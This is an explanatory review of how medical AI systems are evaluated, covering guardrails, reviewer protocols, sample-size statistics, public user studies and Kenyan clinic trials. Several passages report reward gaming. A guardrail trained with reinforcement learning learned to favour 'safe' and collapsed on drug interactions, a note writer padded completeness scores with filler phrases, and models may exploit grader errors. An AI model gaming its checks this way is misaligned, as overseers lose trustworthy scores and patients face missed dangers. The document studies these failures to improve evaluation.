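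The revisions may also have made some notes worse. Among 183 notes that went through more than one round, completeness rose in 176, but similarity to the reference note fell in 165. Fatehi and colleagues explain that the checker rewards listing everything, while the reference notes are more selective. GPT-4.1 gained some of its completeness points by writing phrases such as "Not documented" about three or four times per note.

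Some evidence also supports the system. Before any notes went to GPT-4.1, the small model's accepted notes were more similar to the reference notes than its rejected ones were, even though the checks did not measure this similarity.

The system compares the note with the conversation, not with medical knowledge. If a doctor says "250 milligrams of spironolactone" but means 25, a note that records 250 is faithful to the conversation and can pass. To catch the mistake, the hospital needs a separate check against a table of doses. Even with the transcript, the checks can accept a note in which one in ten claims is a suspected fabrication, as long as the second model grades none of them as critical.

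### A general medical guardrail

LingSante MedGuard is a guardrail that checks medical answers for many kinds of risk. It is separate from the MedGuard benchmark and from Khosravi and colleagues' prescription guardrails. Its developers first trained one model to judge answers and six others in narrower skills, such as applying rules, checking calculations, searching for evidence and finding the faulty sentence. They then trained a single model to imitate all seven. This model labels each answer "safe" or "unsafe" and gives a reason. It should label an answer "unsafe" if it lacks the information to rule out a serious concern.

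The scores below are F1, which combines the share of unsafe answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Half the test answers are unsafe, so random guessing would score about 50.

| Test | Qwen3.5-27B, the starting model | LingSante MedGuard 27B | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 11 tests | 78.7 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| Drug interactions | 49.6 | 59.1 | 57.2 |
| Contraindications | 58.6 | 63.1 | 66.7 |

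The average is impressive, but results on drug interactions are only a little better than guessing. Too little training data is not an obvious explanation, because the judging model was trained on 16,000 examples about interactions. Wrong labels are also an unlikely cause, because physicians who reviewed 500 of the safety examples agreed with 98.6% of the labels. The simplest explanation is that there are too many pairs of drugs for a model to memorize reliably. A database can return the exact entry for any pair it contains.

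The training labels also have the limits of their source. A drug pair is labelled "safe" if a fixed copy of the records lists no interaction between the two drugs, so the guardrail is trained to treat a pair as safe even when the records are missing an interaction. Any recorded interaction, even a minor one, makes the pair "unsafe", so a guardrail that learned this rule perfectly would also flag useful combinations such as lisinopril with spironolactone.

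False alarms were common when models checked calculations too. The largest model trained for this task caught 94.0% of the unsafe cases, but only 75.5% of its alarms were correct. If half the cases were unsafe, as its overall accuracy implies, it wrongly flagged about 30% of the safe ones. An ordinary program can do the arithmetic exactly, which would leave the model to judge whether the formula suits the patient.

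The developers also trained the smallest version with reinforcement learning, and it learned to favour the answer "safe". Its score on drug interactions fell from 57.2 to 14.6. A guardrail, like the model it supervises, can therefore learn to exploit its reward function. Searching for evidence helps, but not enough to make the guardrail reliable. The 27B version was right 77.8% of the time in tests where it could search before judging medical answers.

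### What to train and what to look up

Training suits knowledge that changes slowly and applies to most patients, as well as skills that can't be written down in a table. It is better for the model to look up facts that change, or that depend on exact numbers, each time it needs them.

| Knowledge | Where to put it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How potassium affects the heart; asking about other drugs before discussing a new one; explaining a risk clearly | Training | It rarely changes, and the model needs it in almost every conversation. |
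| Drug interactions, doses, current guidelines and emergency numbers | Retrieval from a dated source | They change or vary by country, and a close guess can be dangerous. |
| Allergies, recent test results and current medicines | The patient's record, read each time | They belong to one person and may have changed since yesterday. |
| Maximum doses, forbidden combinations and follow-up after a disclosure of self-harm | A fixed rule applied to every answer, in addition to training | A single failure could cause severe harm, and a program can test the rule exactly. |
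| Questions on which guidelines disagree | Retrieval of both, with a clinician's decision on which to follow | Training would hide the disagreement. |

Training still has to teach a model when to look up drug interactions, because a model with no trained knowledge of them would not search when it needed to. Fixed rules miss whatever the people who wrote them did not foresee. If an answer still breaks a rule after several corrections, it should go to a pharmacist or doctor instead of the patient.

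Checking a model's answers as it gives them is most useful when the check uses a different source from the training. A second database might include the trimethoprim entry that the first one lacks. However, Shareef and colleagues' results suggest that the two databases would often disagree, and a pharmacist would have to decide which disagreements matter.

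## What must clinicians check, and how many cases does it take?

A second database can catch a forbidden drug pair, but someone with clinical training still has to read the answers. Many studies skip this step or report too little about it. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 157 studies of healthcare systems that look up information in text or a graph before answering.

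| What the studies reported | Number of studies |
| --- | --- |
| Human evaluation | 94 of 157 |
| Agreement between the human raters | 26 of those 94 |
| A formal evaluation of safety | 45 of 157 |
| A language model as judge | 41 of 157 |
| Safeguards against the judge's bias | 15 of those 41 |
| Testing in a clinical workflow, prospectively or in deployment | 17 of 157 |

The table may overstate how well the field evaluates its systems, because human evaluation includes review by people who aren't clinicians, and a formal safety evaluation need not count injuries. Zhao and colleagues also left out systems that receive their knowledge only in training, such as ProKnow.

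### A protocol for reviewing answers

A hospital or developer could organise a review in eight steps:

1. Before anyone sees a result, write down what the system is for, which errors count as serious and how often each may occur.
2. Choose cases by risk, from real questions where possible, and keep them away from the developers.
3. Recruit at least two reviewers per answer from the relevant specialty, none of whom built the system or wrote its knowledge source.
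4. Have clinicians answer the same cases, to show what patients get now.
5. Put all the answers in one format and shuffle them, so that reviewers don't know who wrote which.
6. Rate correctness, omissions, severity of harm and likelihood of harm separately.
7. Settle disagreements by discussion or with another reviewer, but keep the original ratings.
8. Report every serious error, with a rate and an interval for each risk group.

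The cases have to give the model a chance to fail each of the seven goals for a valid and safe answer.

| Goal | Cases to include | What the reviewer records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual correctness | Questions with a false premise, and topics on which the advice has recently changed | Each false statement and the evidence against it |
| Fit to the patient | Pairs of patients who differ in one fact, such as kidney function | Whether the advice changed when it should have |
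| Completeness | Questions that don't mention the main danger | Anything missing from a list the reviewer wrote before reading the answer |
| Correct urgency | Emergencies in everyday words, and harmless problems that sound similar | How soon the patient needs care, and how soon the answer tells them to seek it |
| Adherence to procedure | Conversations that need the whole procedure, and others in which the model should abandon it | The first step that the model missed or took out of order |
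| Stated uncertainty | Records with an important test result removed | Claims that are firmer than the record allows |
| Referral or silence | Requests the model should hand over, and ordinary ones it should answer | Unsafe answers and needless refusals, counted separately |

### Choosing the cases

A system's overall score depends heavily on the mix of cases. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, tested three systems that answer questions from patients who have had plastic surgery. One looked up facts in a knowledge graph, one searched passages of text, and one combined the two. By majority vote, three clinicians judged the combined system's answers correct for 242 of 250 questions, or 96.8%.

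However, 200 of the questions were routine and 30 were deliberately irrelevant, such as "What is the weather today?" Only 20 described emergencies, but these accounted for five of the combined system's six errors on medical questions. One of those five questions described a hot, swollen, painful leg, which suggests a blood clot that could travel to the lungs and kill the patient. Because there were so few emergencies, the 95% interval for the system's success rate on them is wide, from 53% to 89%.

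A better test would include far more emergencies than patients normally report, and then adjust for this when estimating the overall rate. Suppose high-risk questions make up 5% of real use but half of a 400-case test. If the model makes four serious errors in the 200 high-risk cases and none in the 200 routine ones, its raw error rate is 1%. The estimate for real use is

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.1%.

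As with an audit of a knowledge graph, the hospital needs to see the 2% as well as the overall rate.

The test cases also have to be independent of the system. Prabha and colleagues used 50 of their 250 questions to adjust the systems' settings and then kept them in the test. They also took the reference answers from the same documents the systems searched, so an error in those documents could have affected both the systems' answers and the marking.

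DrugGPT has a similar problem, because it was tested partly against a source it can consult. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which three language models cooperate to look up drug knowledge, including on Drugs.com, and write an answer. DrugGPT scored 97.1% on a test of drug interactions and GPT-4 scored 62.8%, but the researchers had used the Drugs.com interaction checker to confirm which pairs did not interact. They also took the interactions for a Covid vaccine test from Drugs.com, choosing ones too recent for GPT-4 to have seen in training. That prevents leakage through GPT-4's training data, but DrugGPT could still look up the answers on Drugs.com.

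### Choosing the reviewers and hiding the author

Reviewers need to know the specialty well enough to notice what an answer leaves out. A hospital pharmacist would probably notice a missing potassium test sooner than a surgeon. Reviewers also need some independence from the system. The three clinicians in the postoperative study belonged to the research team. They were not told which system had produced each answer, but they may have recognised the graph system's answers, which were only about half as long as the others.

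Blinding reviewers is difficult with knowledge-infused systems because many of them cite their sources. Two medical experts compared DrugGPT's output with GPT-4's on 100 samples without being told which was which, but Zhou and colleagues had designed DrugGPT to show its evidence, which could have given it away. Putting all answers in one format helps. Evaluators can also ask reviewers to guess the author of each answer. If reviewers guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has failed and the report should say so.

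Reviewers also need practice with the rating form. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* describes this training in its evaluation of DR.KNOWS, a system that finds relevant paths in a UMLS graph and adds them to a model's prompt. Two senior physicians refined the instructions on five sample cases and trained two medical professionals to use them. The trainees could start rating only when their agreement with the physicians and with each other reached a kappa of 0.7.

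### Rating omissions and harm separately

The DR.KNOWS team adapted its review form from the Safer DX Instrument, a questionnaire for assessing the safety of diagnoses. Reviewers rated whether the model had understood the patient's note, reasoned correctly and recalled true and relevant facts, and recorded whether it had left out the support for a diagnosis. The form did not cover how badly an error could hurt the patient, so trivial and lethal errors would count equally.

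DrugGPT's reviewers assessed safety only by comparing pairs of outputs. They judged DrugGPT's output safer than GPT-4's in 59% of comparisons and GPT-4's safer in 23%, with 18% tied. These figures don't show how often either system was dangerous, because one output can be judged safer even when both are safe or both omit a vital warning.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used a more informative rating form in Kenya. Pairs of family physicians rated written answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on 11 qualities, with separate ratings for omissions, likelihood of harm and possible severity of harm. Local doctors' answers averaged 3.68 for likelihood of harm and 3.16 for severity, a difference that a single safety score would have hidden.

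Averages can still hide rare dangers. The best average for likelihood of harm was 4.81, over 507 cases. Even with that average, 24 answers could have received the worst score, 1, if all the others had received 5. A safety report therefore needs to give the number of answers at each score and describe the worst answers.

### What agreement between reviewers shows

Suppose two reviewers read 300 answers and mark each one as dangerous or not.

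| | B: dangerous | B: not dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: dangerous | 2 | 4 |
| A: not dangerous | 4 | 290 |

They agree on 292 answers, or 97.3%, which sounds excellent. But each calls only 2% of the answers dangerous, so they would agree on most answers even if they made their choices at random. The agreement expected by chance is

0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608,

and kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they cover:

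kappa = (0.9733 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.32.

The reviewers' agreement was poor. Between them, they considered ten of the answers dangerous, but they agreed on only two. Someone has to examine the other eight before the hospital can know whether the model made two serious errors or as many as ten.

A high kappa can also hide disagreement about the most dangerous answers. Suppose two reviewers rate 300 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They both accept 195, both reject 95 and disagree on ten, with each reviewer accepting five that the other rejects. Kappa is 0.925, but those ten could include every potentially fatal answer. Reviewers, like models, can also agree because they miss the same errors.

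Agreement between reviewers is little evidence that a model's answers are safe. In the postoperative study, reviewers judged the answers very consistently (kappa 0.854), and they found the five mishandled emergencies among those answers.

In the Kenyan study, agreement between reviewers ranged from −0.10 to 0.55 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The values may be low partly because most of the models' scores were high, and kappa tends to fall when scores vary little. Even so, agreement this low makes small differences between models hard to trust.

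The rule for settling disagreements also affects the result. In the Kenyan study, reviewers discussed scores that differed by more than one point. If they still disagreed, a third reviewer decided. When the scores differed by one point, the researchers kept the lower one, which is sensibly cautious. The postoperative study used a majority vote, so three of the combined system's answers counted as correct although one of the three clinicians had rejected them. For a possible breach of a hard constraint, one reviewer's objection should be enough to trigger a discussion, because that reviewer may be the only one who noticed the problem.

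### How many cases?

If a model makes serious errors at a rate p, the chance that n independent cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence. The answer is very close to

p = 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest rate still compatible | Chance of this clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
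| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A review of 300 cases with no serious errors can therefore rule out a serious-error rate much above 1%, but ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such cases. If reviewers find one serious error, the upper limit on the rate becomes about 4.7/n for n cases, and the hospital needs roughly 4,700 cases to make the same claim.

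Even a very safe model could fail such a test. A model with a true serious-error rate of 1 in 10,000 still has a 26% chance of making at least one serious error in 3,000 cases. The plan should therefore set out in advance what happens after one error. Otherwise, evaluators will be tempted to explain it away.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Thirty cases reworded ten times each give 300 answers, but if the model handles every version of a case similarly, those answers may provide little more evidence than 30 cases. Thirty clean cases are compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice four out of five, 300 clean cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.25% instead of 1%.

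The same arithmetic applies within each specialty. In the Kenyan study, Mwaniki and colleagues drew up to 46 cases from each of 12 areas of care, but had only 18 for palliative care. A model that made no serious errors in those 18 cases could still have a true serious-error rate as high as 15% in palliative care. The researchers acknowledge that their sample is too small to compare the models in each area.

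At five minutes per answer, reviewing 3,000 cases would take each reviewer 250 hours. A hospital might reasonably reserve this effort for the errors it most needs to prevent, such as dangerous doses, and accept less precise estimates for minor errors, such as omitting a cough.

### Comparing two systems

When two systems answer the same questions, only the questions on which one succeeds and the other fails can separate them. In the postoperative study, text search alone was right on 94.8% of questions and the combined system on 96.8%. They were both right on 237 questions and both wrong on eight. The combined system won the remaining five. If the systems were equally good, the chance of all five going the same way would be

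2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625,

the same as five coin tosses all landing alike. Prabha and colleagues rightly call the comparison inconclusive. They also point out that the combined system had copied 112 of its answers from the text-search system, as it was designed to do when its own answer was missing or weaker. The study therefore provides little evidence that adding a knowledge graph to text search helps patients.

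Small samples can also hide harm. In the DR.KNOWS evaluation, the model omitted the support for a diagnosis in 15 of 92 notes with the graph and in nine of 92 without it. The paper reports no significant increase in omissions (P = 0.16). But treating the two sets as independent samples gives a 95% interval from about three fewer omissions per 100 notes with the graph to 16 more, so the study can't rule out that the graph made omissions much more common. Detecting a true difference as large as the one observed (16% against 10%) four times out of five would take roughly 400 notes for each version.

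### Comparing with current care

To interpret a model's error rate, a hospital needs to know how often clinicians make the same error. The Kenyan study compared five models from 2025 with 51 local doctors, using cases that nurses had written from their own work. Six experienced family physicians rated the answers without being told who had written them.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 5 | Doctors | Range of the five models |
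| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Few critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Little irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

A model scored 4.16 for omissions and the doctors scored 2.58, which suggests that the model could help. Without the doctors' scores, a reader might conclude that the model was too unreliable to use. The researchers had removed 231 poor or incomplete answers by doctors from the full collection before drawing their sample, which would tend to raise the doctors' scores.

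But the doctors and the models had different tasks. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse, and could leave out what any nurse would know. The models were prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare and to draw on local guidelines. The doctors' typical answer was 100 words, while the models' ranged from 377 to 1,015. Longer answers have more room for warnings, and the difference in length could also have revealed whether a doctor or a model wrote an answer. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, which reflects staffing in many Kenyan clinics but would be the wrong baseline for a ward run by senior specialists.

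A fairer comparison would give both sides the same instructions and let the doctors use the references they normally consult. It would also include routine safeguards, so if a pharmacist checks every prescription on a ward, the baseline would be the doctor's prescription after that check.

Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. A nurse has already decided which facts to include, so the case can't test whether the model would have asked about spironolactone. Nobody examines the patient, the patient doesn't get worse halfway through, and the clinic never runs out of the recommended drug. Mwaniki and colleagues note that some of the doctors' lower scores may reflect sensible allowances for scarce resources. Testing whether a busy nurse would find the one urgent instruction in a 1,015-word answer requires a trial with users.

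### Changing the question

The postoperative system that relied on the knowledge graph alone answered only 56.0% of questions correctly, partly because patients' informal wording didn't match the terms in the graph. The graph contained the relevant facts, but the system could not connect "can I have a bath?" with an entry on shower restrictions, or "my scar is itchy" with wound pruritus, the medical term for itching.

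To test for this, reviewers could ask patients to put each question in their own words, including patients who spell badly or are writing in a second language. A clinician then has to confirm that every version should get the same answer. Reviewers should report how many cases have at least one failed version. If a model answers nine out of ten versions correctly in each of 100 cases, its average is 90%, but every case includes a version it gets wrong.

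Testing with missing data means removing one important fact at a time. With a complete record, the correct output might be advice that the man with heart failure start lisinopril and have a blood test within a week. The output should instead request a potassium result if that is missing, or include a question about what else he takes if his list of medicines is missing. If the advice stays the same each time, the model is probably filling in the missing facts without evidence or not using the record.

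Contradictions between the patient's note and what the system retrieves are also worth testing. In one DR.KNOWS example, the note listed no known drug allergies, but the system retrieved a path about an allergy to an antihistamine. Reviewers should see what the system retrieved as well as its answer, so they can tell whether an error came from the retrieval or from the model that used the result. In the same example, the system retrieved the correct diagnosis of cirrhosis, but the model left it out of its answer.

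Each patient group needs its own results. A test of 300 cases divided equally among six groups has only 50 cases per group, and finding no serious errors in 50 cases is still compatible with a serious error rate of 6%. Reviewers also need matched cases, like those in the MedGuard benchmark, because they can't detect unequal treatment by reading one answer at a time. In the Kenyan study, doctors and models all scored above 4.8 for avoiding demographic bias, but a reviewer who reads a reasonable answer about a woman's chest pain can't know whether a man would have received more urgent advice.

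The groups should include people who read with difficulty and people who speak other languages. The postoperative systems' answers required about 12 years of schooling to read, while the study's target for patient information was eight. Prabha and colleagues did not test the systems across languages, health literacy levels or demographic groups, and they say this testing must happen before patients use them. The Kenyan test used only English, although many consultations there take place in Swahili or a mixture of languages.

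### Validating an automated grader

Few hospitals can spare clinicians for 250 hours of reading, so a language model often does some of the grading. HealthBench's grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, but safety reviewers also need to know which errors a grader misses.

In the postoperative study, clinicians provided the main accuracy results, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model that had written the answers, assessed hallucinations and safety. Prabha and colleagues acknowledge that models may favour their own output. The model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores to pass or fail, counting a safety score of 3 as safe.

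The validation compared the judge's ranking of the three systems with the clinicians' ranking. Both placed the graph-only system well below the other two, but its answers were so much worse that almost any judge would have done the same. Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a judge that ranked them at random would match the clinicians one time in six.

A ranking also can't show whether the judge caught the mishandled emergencies. The judge marked 27 of the combined system's answers as factually incorrect, while the clinicians marked eight, so they disagreed on at least 19. The researchers say the different rating scales ruled out a case-by-case correlation. But after converting the judge's scores to pass or fail, they could have compared its correctness ratings with the clinicians' for all 750 answers.

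To validate a grader, clinicians first need a set of answers that includes many dangerous ones. A random sample is not enough, because if serious errors occur once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 300 will probably contain none. The best examples are real mistakes by earlier versions of the system, since deliberately inserted mistakes may be easier to spot.

Suppose clinicians agree that 60 of 300 answers are dangerous, and the grader flags 54 of those 60. It catches 90%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 95%. The six it missed should be examined. If all six are dangerous because they leave something out, the grader is unfit for checking completeness, even if its overall catch rate is high. The clinicians should also count how many of the 240 safe answers it flagged, since each false alarm will take up their time.

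The grader can then help with a larger review. Suppose it reads 3,000 new answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Clinicians read about 150 flagged answers and, as a safeguard, a random 300 of the rest. If they find nothing serious among the flagged answers, and the grader really does catch 90% of serious errors, the highest compatible rate is

3 / (3,000 × 0.9) = 0.11%.

If the catch rate is 80%, the bottom of its interval, the limit is about 0.13%. Both figures assume that new errors resemble those in the validation set. If the model starts making a kind of mistake the grader can't recognise, only the random sample can catch it, and finding no errors in 300 randomly sampled answers rules out only error rates above about 1%.

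Clinicians need to repeat the validation when the grader, its instructions or the system it grades changes. This matters most when developers trained the model to score well with that grader, because the model may have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, as Mahmoud and colleagues found. The final review should therefore use a different grader and new ratings from clinicians.

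## Do good test results hold when patients and clinicians use the system?

Clinicians who grade a model's answers usually start with a question that contains the important facts, and they read each answer to the end. Patients and busy doctors often leave out important facts and don't read the whole answer. For example, a man with heart failure may not mention that he takes spironolactone, or his doctor may click past a warning about potassium. A system that passes expert review can therefore still fail in use, and only a study with real users will show whether it does.

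### When members of the public ask

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford published the largest study of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) describes the design. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to read medical scenarios written by doctors and say what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. One scenario was about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another was about a new mother who was always breathless and exhausted. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used its usual resources, such as a search engine.

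| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. The models lost most of their ability to identify conditions when people used them. Even without a user, when given the whole scenario, the models chose a wrong action more than 40% of the time.

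The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* adds that small changes in wording could produce very different answers, and that users struggled to tell good advice from bad when an answer contained both.

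The system can't look up an interaction with a drug nobody has mentioned, so a better drug table would not solve the first of these problems. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, asks whether Britain's National Health Service should help patients use chatbots more safely. That might help, but a frightened person with chest pain may forget what they were taught. Training the model to ask for missing facts, as ProKnow tries to do for depression and anxiety, puts less burden on the patient.

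All three models came out in 2024, so they were nearly two years old when the study appeared. Newer models may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness. A real patient knows more about their own symptoms but may be too ill or worried to describe them well.

### Emergencies and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. About a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users already asked it about health, according to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026). The patient safety organisation ECRI ranked the misuse of chatbots as the biggest health technology hazard of 2026.

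Within days of the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT Health judged how urgently patients needed care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms alone and one that also included test results or examination findings. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down or exaggerated the problem. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, or 960 responses. Three physician co-authors independently set the correct answers and agreed closely (kappa 0.90).

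Half of the descriptions had a single correct level of urgency:

| Correct advice | Descriptions | Responses that gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 48.4% |

In 33 of the 64 emergency responses, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to hospital. However, the four emergency descriptions came from only two scenarios, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned the same man with asthma. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the system advised going to hospital in all 128 responses. Including these responses reduces the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the system misses emergencies in real use, but the asthma result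 shows that it can miss the same emergency repeatedly.

The other emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. All five errors occurred when the description included test results. In one response, ChatGPT Health called the patient's normal potassium and creatinine reassuring, although ketoacidosis is an emergency whatever those results are. ChatGPT Health made four of the errors in its eight responses for a Black patient and one in its eight for a white patient. These numbers are too small to show bias. Across the whole study, the difference between Black and white patients was not statistically significant, but the data could not rule out a substantial difference.

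The high error rate for harmless problems is less worrying, and some of these errors are debatable. When ChatGPT Health was given only the symptoms of a young man's sore throat, it usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. When a negative strep test was added, it always recommended staying at home. Some doctors would also want that test result before reassuring him.

In borderline cases, the advice changed in 13.3% of responses when the description included a friend's or relative's opinion, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. But 30 of the 32 changed answers remained medically acceptable.

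More alarmingly, ChatGPT Health displayed its banner linking to a suicide helpline for only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. One described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, even though normal blood tests do not make him safer. Every response did tell him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. The failure shows that developers have to test their safeguards on realistic messages as carefully as they test the model.

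The test required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, so it could not answer as it might in a normal conversation, for example by asking whether the inhaler was helping. It also ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini. More recent models did better in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, although the cases were different. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough on 8% of 50 high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 16% and Grok 4.1 on 22%.

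### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

The best evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks their notes during each visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice. AI Consult uses GPT-4o with a prompt containing summaries of clinical guidelines and details of local care, so it is a simple knowledge-infused system.

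*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the officers in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used it. Two OpenAI models then rated notes using the same instructions. The table shows how much less common errors were among officers with AI Consult.

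| Type of error | Physicians' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings | o3's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The physicians' ratings imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, so most of these errors still occurred with the tool. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, with kappa between 0.22 and 0.29.

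The models' ratings mostly showed larger benefits than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because AI Consult is also a language model that assesses notes. An officer who edits a note until the red alert disappears may be learning to write notes that such models rate highly. This would make the evaluation circular, even though nobody trained the model on the scores. The physicians' ratings avoid this circularity but still depend on the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better record-keeping.

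Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of quality, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%).

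Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. Two reports concerned deaths. The tool had generated red alerts in both cases, but one officer was in the control group and could not see them, and it is unclear whether the other saw them. AI Consult also failed to warn about a drug that was unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, the kind of danger a fixed rule can catch.

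The tool's effect depended heavily on how Penda introduced it. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then made the software more reliable, coached officers and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Visits took longer with AI Consult, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. OpenAI funded the study, and several OpenAI employees were co-authors.

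### The randomised trial

A largely different research team then tested AI Consult on a measure closer to patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

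Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At the busiest clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. The most likely effect was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but anything from 13 fewer to one more was plausible.

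Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI Consult. But the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs, and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly improve, so the written plans may have improved without changing what patients received. Two weeks may also be too short to detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. If she had missed it, the child might still have seemed well enough two weeks later.

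The trial's setting may also have hidden a benefit. Penda already audited its care regularly, and colleagues could share what they had learned from the tool. The researchers offered no extra incentives to use it, whereas the earlier study included coaching.

Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, but they warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients.

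### Automation bias

Reviewers in the Kenyan trial also examined 1,000 of the red alerts. They judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Most of the lost benefit therefore came from officers not fully following good advice. But persuading them to follow more alerts could also lead them to follow more unsafe advice.

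Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it's wrong. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a trial in Pakistan, lists possible causes, including long shifts, overconfidence in technology and a feeling that responsibility is shared with the machine. People may also let the machine do some of their thinking.

In a mid-2025 trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. One group received correct suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted the suggestions, and those who received the flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

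Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that physicians scored 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with correct advice. The errors were in three of the six cases. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the 11.6-point average difference means they scored about 23 points lower on the cases with errors.

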